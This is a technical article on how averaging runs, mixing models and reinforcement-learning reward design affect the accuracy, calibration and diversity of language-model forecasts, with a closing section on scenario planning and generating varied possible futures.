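If runs are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten of them cuts the variance from σ² to 0.1σ². If their correlation is 0.8, averaging ten cuts it only to 0.82σ², the same reduction as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22). At that correlation, no number of runs is equivalent to more than 1.25 independent forecasts (1/0.8).

Runs of one model are correlated in this sense because they use the same weights and often the same evidence. If a model tends to give a negotiated reopening a probability of 0.55 when the true probability is 0.40, its runs will scatter around 0.55. Averaging them gives a more precise estimate of the 0.55, just as counting did for the 0.68.

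Averaging forecasts reduces error by an amount that depends on how much they disagree. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their disagreement, measured as their average squared distance from the mean. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies this identity, which dates from 1994, to language models.

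For an event that happens, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast lies 0.1 from their mean of 0.7, so their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.01. Subtracting that from 0.10 gives the mean's squared error of 0.09, which matches (1 − 0.7)². If the event doesn't happen, the forecasts' squared errors average 0.50, the disagreement is still 0.01, and the mean's squared error is 0.49. The mean's squared error can never exceed the forecasts' average squared error, but it can exceed that of the best forecast, which was 0.04 when the event happened.

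Disagreement alone doesn't make the average forecast more accurate. If the forecasts were 0.4 and 1.0, the disagreement would rise to 0.09, but the members' average error would rise to 0.18 and the mean would still score 0.09. Scattering one model's runs more widely around the same mean therefore doesn't help. Variety is useful when it comes from forecasts that are about as accurate as the others but wrong in different cases.

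### How much averaging helps in practice

Alur and colleagues measured how much combining repeated runs of one system improves its forecasts. In their system, the AIA Forecaster, several copies of a model independently search the news and each produce a probability. On the ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. Averaging ten runs lowered the score to 0.1140, an improvement of about 4%, and taking the median gave nearly the same result, 0.1138.

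By the identity, the improvement of 0.0042 roughly equals the average disagreement, so a typical run was about 6 or 7 percentage points from its group's mean. Averaging n independent runs of one system removes a fraction 1 − 1/n of the run-to-run variance, or 80% with five runs and 90% with ten. In the researchers' separate test on 1,610 prediction-market questions, most of the gain likewise came from the first five runs, and using up to 15 added only a little more.

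*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a larger gain with GPT-5.1 and a search tool. The mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1417, compared with 0.1517 for one run. Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should sum to 1, and the squared error on this check fell by 76%. If all the incoherence came from independent noise, averaging ten runs would have cut the squared error by 90%, so some of the incoherence is probably systematic.

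Replacing the average with a language model's judgement can lose the gain from averaging. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to pick the best of ten forecasts, the score was 0.1191, and when they let it combine the forecasts freely, the score was 0.1168. Both are worse than the simple mean, and they found that the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervising model did better, at 0.1125, when it could settle disagreements by running new searches, which gave it evidence that the average didn't include.

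These are worthwhile improvements to stated probabilities, but they don't show that ten runs would reveal the less likely ways an event could unfold, because every run answered the same yes-or-no question.

### Mixing different models

Aitchison and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of forecasts among several models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had fine-tuned on forecasting questions. For each question, every model received the same research, so differences between runs didn't come from finding different articles.

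The researchers measured how much two models disagree using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two forecasts of the same event, this is the average of each forecast's KL divergence from their mean. It is zero when the forecasts are equal, and it counts a given gap more heavily near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have a divergence of 0.024, while the equally distant 0.01 and 0.21 have a divergence of 0.062. The extra weight is reasonable because the second pair differs over whether the event is almost impossible.

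GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini's, while those from Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model differed more. The researchers then scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost if the team has to do without it |
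|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest model to replace. Swapping GPT-5 for Gemini, or the reverse, lost almost no accuracy, as you would expect if their forecasts were nearly the same.

A gain of 1.7 points is small on a scale that runs from 0 for a forecast of 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. Raising a forecast from 0.700 to 0.708 on an event that happens adds about as much. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the researchers treat the sizes as indicative and only the ranking as robust. The ranking also deserves some caution, because they chose the best team and measured its advantage on the same 113 questions.

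The limit of three forecasts per model also ruled out single-model teams, so the test of 101 teams couldn't have favoured one. A separate test with adjustable weights did allow them. Mixing Gemini and GPT-5 gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two alone, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. Aitchison and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that adding a different model helps more than running a similar one again, but the exact combination may not carry over to other questions or newer models.

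*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the general point. It sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best member when their forecasts were combined using weights fitted to past results.

Finding such a pair in advance is harder. Only 28% of the 1,121 pairs reached that standard with fitted weights, and 6% did with a plain average. Fitted weights don't have to sum to 1, so they can correct a shared bias as well as combine information. However, Peng and colleagues found that correcting the individual forecasts didn't generally explain the gains. Larger teams added little. The number of groups with a successful team was 12 for teams of three forecasters and 11 for teams of four or five,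 as one would expect if later members mostly repeated the errors of earlier ones.

### Where shared errors come from

Different models may make the same mistakes because of post-training, but there are other explanations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise and lists shared training data, RLHF and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

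The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared judgement than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their judgements were unrelated. For the same reason, 0.77 can't be used in the formula for the variance of a mean, which requires the correlation between the forecasts' differences from the true probability. Those differences can't be observed for events that happen only once.

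Spiro has some evidence that the models' bias comes from their pretraining data. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Across five subject areas, their pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters on questions that closed before ChatGPT existed. The models could have absorbed this bias from human writing before any post-training. With only five subject areas, however, the resemblance could be chance.

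Forecasting systems can have the same problem without any language-model post-training. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined infectious-disease models built by different groups. Averaging should have improved the forecasts by 97% if the models' errors had been unbiased and independent, but it improved them by 34%. In one analysis, 14 models formed a single cluster with an average correlation of 0.86. Separate teams can evidently make similar errors because they share data and use similar methods.

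Post-training could still add to the overlap, for example when developers fine-tune on answers from the same few models, as Olmo 3's developers did. To measure its contribution, researchers would need forecasts of the same future events from several base models and their post-trained versions. If the post-trained versions agreed with each other more than their accuracy could explain, post-training would be a likely cause.

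## What happens when a model is trained by reinforcement learning to forecast?

A forecasting model rewarded for naming the right outcome learns to repeat the most likely one. But if the reward depends on how accurate its stated probability is, the model can learn to report its uncertainty correctly, even while it writes almost the same answer on every run.

### Three rewards for the same event

A reward for naming the right outcome favours the most likely answer, as it did with the endings of the closure. Suppose a model forecasts many events that each have a 30% chance of happening, and nothing in the prompts shows which ones will. If it earns 1 for each right answer and says "yes" with frequency s, its average reward is 0.3s + 0.7(1 − s), or 0.7 − 0.4s, so the best policy is to answer "no" every time.

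Now suppose the model states a probability p and training minimises the Brier score. The expected loss is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21. The loss is lowest at p = 0.3, where it is 0.21, and rises to 0.30 if the model states zero. For any true probability t, the expected loss is (p − t)² + t(1 − t), and only the first term depends on the forecast.

The squared term also penalises variation between runs. If the true probability is 0.3, a model that forecasts 0.2 on half its runs and 0.4 on the other half is right on average, but its expected loss is 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a model that forecasts 0.3 every time. The Brier reward therefore favours giving the same forecast on every run.

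A different reward can make a model sample each answer at the correct frequency. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes such a reward for a model that picks one option from a list. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the option it picked. The average policy gradient under this reward is the sum over options of (c − p) times the gradient of p, where p is the option's probability and c is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. That sum is half the gradient that would reduce the Brier score.

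| What the model writes | Reward | Best policy for a 30% event |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 if right | "No" every time |
| A probability | Minus the squared error | "0.3" every time |
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 if right, minus the probability of the answer given | "Yes" in 30% of runs |

The last reward requires the probability of the chosen option, which is easy to compute for "yes" but not for an outcome that a model can describe in thousands of ways. Most forecasting research has used stated probabilities.

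### Learning from one outcome

Training shows the model whether an event happened, but not how probable it was. If an event with a 30% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1 has a squared-error loss of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.3 has a loss of 0.09, so the forecast of 0.1 does better by 0.08. If the event happens, the losses are 0.81 and 0.49, and the forecast of 0.3 does better by 0.32. On average, the correct forecast's loss is 0.04 lower, but it does worse on 70% of such questions.

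The advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.18. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 84 independent questions, assuming the model recognises all 84 as the same kind of event.

GRPO, which compares a group of sampled answers to each question, makes this worse if it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.3, and half of a group states 0.1 while the other half states 0.3. Before the division, the forecasts of 0.1 get an advantage of +0.04 if the event doesn't happen and −0.16 if it does. The average is −0.02, so training correctly discourages them. The standard deviation is 0.04 and 0.16 in these two cases, so the division turns the advantages into +1 and −1. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, and training favours 0.1 over the correct forecast.

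The division removes information about how large an error was and leaves only how often one forecast beats another. The more extreme forecast wins more often as long as it favors the more likely outcome, so this is close to rewarding the model for naming the right outcome.

Bereket and Leskovec's *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true probability. They trained a minimal model to output a number from 0.01 to 0.99. With the standard division, the trained model gave 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division, although both versions were on the right side of 0.5 equally often.

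The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. These experiments used a logarithmic reward, but the researchers' calculations show a similar bias for the Brier score. Clipping, which can reduce token entropy, had no visible effect on calibration.

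The bias also reinforces itself. When forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rewards vary about equally whichever way the event turns out, so the division has little effect. Once the forecasts gather on one side of 0.5, rewards vary more when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalties that would have corrected overconfidence.

A KL penalty pulls forecasts towards those of the reference model. The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each number p by exp(−(p − 0.3)²/β). If the reference model's forecasts scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best policy centres on 0.47 when β is 0.1 and on 0.31 when β is 0.001. Bereket and Leskovec set β to 0.001 in the gene experiment, and their models were still well calibrated without the division, so a weak penalty probably does little harm.

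### Levy's randomised answers

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much a model can learn from single outcomes when the true probabilities are known. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage, so a problem with the answer 30 became an event with a 30% chance.

Levy then trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first earned reward for coming close to the true answer, the second for coming close to a simulated outcome, which was 100 with the given probability and 0 otherwise, and the third only for using the correct format. Levy measured how often each version gave the original answer.

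When the model was trained on simulated outcomes, its performance depended heavily on the random seed used to generate those outcomes. It did nearly as well as the version trained on true answers with one seed, and about as well as the version trained only on format with another. Over several seeds, it averaged 0.65 after 512 examples (standard deviation 0.025), compared with 0.75 for true answers and about 0.675 for format alone.

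Levy concludes that noisy outcomes are usually harmful, but the evidence for this is weak because the gap to the format-only version is just one standard deviation. There is strong evidence that models learn much faster from true probabilities. Noise may not be the only cause of these differences. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says this weakens the results based on outcomes. With the division, a model can gain by answering 0 to a problem whose answer is 30.

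One way to avoid the noise is to use prediction-market prices as targets. If the target is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 scores better than a forecast of 0.1 every time. Levy trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on prices from 512 Polymarket questions, and their forecasts were closer to the market's than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. But a model trained this way learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes.

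Levy also tried training on real outcomes, with a tool that let the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models consistently ended up forecasting 50% for every question, so their forecasts carried no information about the events.

### Training on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had more success with real outcomes in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before its forecast date, and used the Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led it to learn the outcomes themselves.

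With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, since some events are very unlikely. But one of the researchers' example questions is whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and a forecast of exactly zero is hard to defend there.

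After the researchers removed the division, some answers switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or broke down into gibberish, which a reward based only on the final number doesn't directly penalise. They added penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations, and trained the model on another 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. After these changes, 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

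On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215, and the best trained system had 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The best system combined seven runs and used the larger training set. The same training method reached 0.199 with only the original 10,000 questions, so more data and repeated runs together explain part of the gain.

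Mantic, a forecasting company, fine-tuned the gpt-oss-120b model that proved hard to replace in Aitchison and colleagues' mixed team of models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes the training run, which used about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a Brier reward and no division by the standard deviation. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the test. The score is logarithmic, so this gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability the model gave to the actual outcome from about 0.65 to 0.69.

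Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points, and the model never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. The result should also be treated with some caution because the training questions run to December 2025, after the test period. The test questions were new to the model, but it may have learned facts about later events in training that helped it answer them. Turtel and colleagues avoided this risk by testing only on forecasts made after the last training question had resolved.

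### Five scoring rules on the same model

All proper scoring rules have the same best answer, but they differ in how strongly they penalise each kind of error. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in practice. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the reward, and tested it on 965 others. They used neither the division nor a KL penalty, so that the scoring rule alone would determine the incentive.

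The logarithmic score heavily punishes a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. The Brier and spherical scores change more gradually. The other two rewards come from a family of rules that developers can tune to emphasise part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5. Beta(8,8) weights probabilities near 0.5 about 1,300 times as heavily as those near 0.1, so it rewards a model very little for distinguishing a 5% event from a 10% one.

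The researchers also estimated why each model improved. Their method splits the change in Brier score into three parts:

- Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average.
- Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks what actually happens.
- Noise is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with what happens.

The last three columns of the table give each part's contribution as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. Positive numbers are improvements.

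| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | +6.1 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | +5.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | +6.4 | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | +6.6 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | +3.7 | +3.7 | −1.6 |

Every reward improved the forecasts. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored 0.204, and the original model did only moderately better. Most of the improvement came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities more often, which suggests that the original model had expected too many events to happen. A simple correction to the original model's forecasts might have achieved some of the same gain, but the trained models were compared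 only with the uncorrected original.

The forecasts also became somewhat better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. When one event of each kind was paired at random, the original model rated the event that happened as more likely in 72% of pairs, and the Brier-trained model did so in 75%. A uniform correction can't produce that improvement because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged.

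The models trained with the spherical and Beta(8,8) rewards became noisier, though the spherical result is less certain. The Beta(8,8) result held whether the researchers used one forecast per question, the median of five, or all five separately. For the spherical reward, the contribution from noise was +1.1 with single forecasts but −1.5 with medians.

The ranking of the logarithmic and Brier rewards is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the training with both, using three random seeds, the logarithmic reward had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. Its calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 across seeds. In these runs, the Brier reward still added more information and the logarithmic reward left less noise. The researchers ran the other three rewards only once.

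After training, the model's forecasts were more accurate, but forecasts of the same question probably varied less from run to run. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the original model's Brier score by 0.0073, but the trained models' scores by only 0.0026 to 0.0038. This gain depends on how much the forecasts disagree, so they probably varied only a third to a half as much after training, measured by squared distance.

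Closer agreement between runs doesn't necessarily mean less noise. Beta(8,8)'s five forecasts also agreed more closely than the original model's did, but its estimated noise increased. This could happen if the model reacted to the same irrelevant detail in every run.

### Rewarding an answer and its probability together

Many forecasting questions have no fixed list of outcomes. For these, a model can give its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this by adding a correctness reward to the negative Brier score. If the stated probability is q, the total reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

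If a guess has a true probability t of being right and the model states a probability q, the expected reward is 2tq − q². This is highest when q equals t, which gives an expected reward of t². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

Adding the logarithmic score to a reward for correctness can make a deliberate mistake score better than an honest guess. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated probability of zero, earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, earns an average of 0.5 for correctness but loses 0.69 on the logarithmic score. Any honest guess with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores worse on average than the deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules, suitably scaled, avoid this problem.

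They tested the combined reward on a 7-billion-parameter base model. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. The 0.37 error equals the share of wrong answers, as expected if the model claims near-certainty every time. On other kinds of question, calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with correctness alone, and 0.40 for the base model. With the combined reward, confidence also varied less between runs that reached the same answer.

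In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenForecaster, a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. They generated about 52,000 training questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, from news articles.

On these harder questions, Damani and colleagues' reward led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. A guess with probability t of being right has an expected reward of t². At a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown", so training does little to encourage guessing. Adding another point for each right answer raises the expected reward to t + t², or 0.0525 for the same guess. With that change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy improved, and the combined score for accuracy and calibration was as good as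 before.

On a later set of 302 questions, OpenForecaster scored better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on the researchers' version of the Brier score. When trained for accuracy alone, the model was so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time.

Other combined rewards can also discourage a model from attempting hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed combined rewards lowered accuracy mainly on harder questions, compared with training for accuracy alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

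Even a well-designed reward of this kind favours one answer per question. In the shipping example, a guess of negotiated reopening earns an expected 0.16 under Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.56 under OpenForecaster's, while a guess of naval escorts earns 0.06 and 0.31. The best policy under either reward is therefore to write "negotiated reopening, 0.40" on every run. That probability is perfectly calibrated, but a planner would never see the other four endings. This is one reason to train models to produce many hypotheses at once.

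When the possible outcomes are known in advance, developers can base the reward on the model's whole probability distribution. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to predict how fast a program would run on a graphics chip compared with a reference program. The model assigned a probability to each of eight speed ranges. A reward for naming the right range lowered the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.41, and adding a Brier score over all eight ranges lowered it to 0.34.

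The wider reward also made the forecasts more useful for choosing which programs to test, while the correctness reward made them slightly less useful. The model was still poorly calibrated, and a program's speed can be measured repeatedly, unlike the end of a blockade. But the wider reward could also be applied to forecasts of the five endings of a closure, and a model would score best by giving the true probability of each.

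### Did training change which possibilities the models considered?

These studies measured accuracy, calibration and, in a few cases, how much the stated numbers varied. None counted the different causes or outcomes that a model considered before and after it learned to forecast. A scoring rule would give a forecast of 0.30 the same reward whether the model had weighed five ways for the event to happen or thought of only one.

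Mantic's system would be a good place to look for a loss of diversity, because its prompt asks the model to describe when an event might happen using several components, each representing a different scenario that could lead to the event. The final probability is a weighted combination of these components. The published account reports the accuracy of that probability but not whether training changed the number of scenarios or made them more alike.

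Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules shows that the reward affects the written reasoning. The original model's answers averaged 663 tokens, while the trained models' averages ranged from 363 with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8). Length is a poor guide to variety, though, since a long answer can repeat the same argument many times.

Sarfati and colleagues counted the distinct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast, but they have no matching count from before the training. Over ten runs, the model gave an average of 1.9 different answers per question at the lowest temperature and 3.5 at the highest. Its answers seemed to come largely from the news articles in the prompt. It was right on 86–94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% when they didn't. Some of that gap must exist because the questions in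 the first group were easier, but a researcher comparing models before and after training would still need to give both the same articles.

Comparing the written reasons would be harder, because a model can change its forecast without changing the reasons it gives. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time, the stated probability sometimes changed by more than 5 percentage points. In 23% of those cases, the reasoning changed no more than it would have between ordinary repeated runs. A count of the reasons could therefore miss part of the effect of training.

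## What does the loss do to a set of scenarios?

When a model loses diversity, it repeats the expected future more often, and rarer futures take many more runs to find. This is a serious problem for scenario planning, because an organisation has usually already prepared for the expected future. Direct evidence is limited. One training experiment measured the variety of futures that small models listed, and studies of simulated surveys and wargames measured something similar.

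### Shell's exercise

Scenario planning means preparing for several futures without predicting which one will happen. Its best-known example comes from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led much of the early work. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that planning from forecasts worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but forecasting errors became more frequent and sometimes dramatic from the early 1970s. Shell's senior executives received their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, according to an article that Salzburg Global reproduces. The planning group's scenarios ranged from producer states restricting oil supply to continued growth without a crisis.

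An embargo followed in October 1973. In its own account, Shell (2013) writes that its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined such a crisis. *Polyscene* cites a review that found mixed evidence on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision.

*Polyscene* also gives a simplified version of the 1972 exercise. Its scenarios differ on two uncertainties, called drivers: whether the oil producers act together and whether war breaks out in the region. *Polyscene* added the war; Shell's own scenarios were about producers' revenues and oil supply.

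| | Region at peace | Region at war |
|---|---|---|
| Producers act together | The future that most people expected | Producers impose an embargo |
| Producers split | Growth continues | Left unexamined |

### What makes a good set

Planners judge each scenario by four criteria and the whole set by a fifth. A plausible scenario is one that can happen. An internally consistent scenario doesn't contradict itself. For example, an embargo requires united producers, so a story in which the producers split while their embargo stays in force is inconsistent. A relevant scenario changes something the organisation cares about, in this case an importing country's ability to buy oil. A war that doesn't affect oil purchases is irrelevant here. A challenging scenario ends differently from what the organisation expects.

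The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure. Suppose war breaks out in one story and then the producers split, while in another they split before the war. Both end with divided producers and a region at war, so *Polyscene* counts them as one scenario. This rule is strict because it ignores how a future comes about unless the planner includes the cause among the drivers.

None of these criteria concerns how likely a scenario is. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. Wack aimed to change a decision maker's mental model (Polytechnique Insights, *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*).

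Selecting scenarios by likelihood can also leave out the ones with the largest expected losses. Suppose a manufacturer would lose $5 million if the two sides in the shipping example negotiate a reopening, and $200 million if shipping companies abandon the route for good. With probabilities of 0.40 and 0.05, the expected losses are $2 million and $10 million, so the less likely ending deserves more attention. The manufacturer still needs a probability to decide how much to spend on preparing, but it won't ask for one if no scenario includes that ending.

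A narrowed model makes it harder to meet the criterion that scenarios should be challenging. If the manufacturer already expects a negotiated reopening, a model that matches the true probabilities will produce that ending in 8 of 20 answers on average. The narrowed model, which produces it 68% of the time, will do so in about 14.

### How many runs does a rare ending need?

As with pass@k, if a model produces an ending with probability p, the chance that the ending appears at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small. An ending with a probability of 0.05 needs 59 runs. If narrowing cuts that probability to 0.01, as it does for the abandoned route, it needs 299 runs.

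The table shows the formula's results for the abandoned route and the average number of different endings, out of five, in the runs.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the abandoned route: true distribution | Narrowed model | Different endings: true distribution | Narrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

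Running a prompt 299 times is easy, but reading all the answers takes a lot of work. About 203 of the narrowed model's answers would describe a negotiated reopening, and about three would describe an abandoned route.

The calculation assumes a known list of five endings. In a real exercise nobody has that list, so a planner who finds three endings in 50 answers can't tell whether a fourth exists. The calculation also assumes that each answer comes from a separate run. A model that lists several endings in one answer can avoid repeating them, because the earlier ones are in its context.

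### More scenarios, or more futures?

More scenarios do not always mean more variety, though the two are easily confused. Eight scenarios with only two different endings cover fewer outcomes than four that each end differently. QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty* reports that generative AI allowed a pilot project to produce eight scenarios instead of the usual four, and describes the result as "greater diversity and depth".

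In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), researchers asked a language model for three events that could make business schools obsolete. It suggested personalised teaching by AI, employers who prefer practical skills, and students who prefer short online courses. The researchers call these answers reasonable and say they address some of the industry's most frequently acknowledged concerns. The three are similar because in each one something else replaces the degree. Visa rules that kept foreign students away would be a different kind of threat. The researchers did not measure variety, so this example is only an illustration.

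Human planners also repeat themselves. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) reports that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios fit six patterns: business as usual, economic optimism, reformed markets, regional competition, regional sustainability and global sustainable development. A fair test of a language model would therefore compare its scenarios with those from a human workshop, as well as with an ideal list.

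Carlsen also shows how planners can measure how much the scenarios in a set differ. One method calculates the distance between every pair, and for five standard scenarios used in climate research the distances range from 2.2 to 5.6. Given the texts, ChatGPT correctly identified the closest pair. But people had written those scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how varied ChatGPT's own would be.

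*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models produce similar outputs, so a planner should also check that a second company's model adds new outcomes before relying on it for variety.

### Training a model to list possible futures

*Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (Chang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what reinforcement learning does to a set of possible futures. The researchers gave models a news background and a question, such as what to expect from the July 2024 talks between Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Vladimir Putin. The model wrote ten short hypotheses each time, and the researchers ran each prompt 16 times, for a total of 160 hypotheses per question.

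The researchers used two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that most planners would use. They first trained both models with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, in which they had replaced some hypotheses with what actually happened. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions.

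The researchers compared two rewards. Standard GRPO used only a validity reward. Each hypothesis is scored by the highest similarity between its embedding and that of any real event, and the reward is the average score of the ten hypotheses. Because the reward is an average, ten copies of the model's best guess score at least as well as any ten different guesses, so the best policy is to repeat one hypothesis.

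The researchers' method, SCATTER, adds two rewards for diversity. One compares the hypotheses within a response. For each pair, it multiplies their dissimilarity (1 minus their cosine similarity) by the square root of the product of their validity scores, and then averages over all pairs. Including validity stops the model from earning much reward by adding an irrelevant hypothesis. This invented example uses responses with two hypotheses instead of ten.

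| Response | Validity reward | Diversity reward within the response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hypothesis twice, with validity 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Two hypotheses with validity 0.8 and 0.6, and a similarity of 0.5 to each other | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| A hypothesis with validity 0.8 and an irrelevant one with validity 0.1, and a similarity of 0.1 to each other | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

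The other diversity reward compares each response with the other four responses in its training group. It measures how far each hypothesis is from its nearest match in those responses, gives more valid hypotheses more weight, and scales the result by the response's overall validity. A response therefore gets a higher reward for covering something that the others don't.

### What happened to the variety

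The next table gives Qwen's results on 456 questions from the OpenForecast dataset about events in 2024. Pass@1 is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the ten hypotheses in a single response matched a real event, according to a judge model. Pass@16 is the same percentage for all 160 hypotheses from 16 responses. The last two columns give the percentage and number of those 160 that were relevant and were not near-duplicates of an earlier one.

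| Version of Qwen | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Unique valid hypotheses (%) | Number out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.96 | 25.88 | 5.07 | 8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.51 | 23.68 | 7.10 | 11.4 |
| Plain GRPO | 11.84 | 25.66 | 0.87 | 1.4 |
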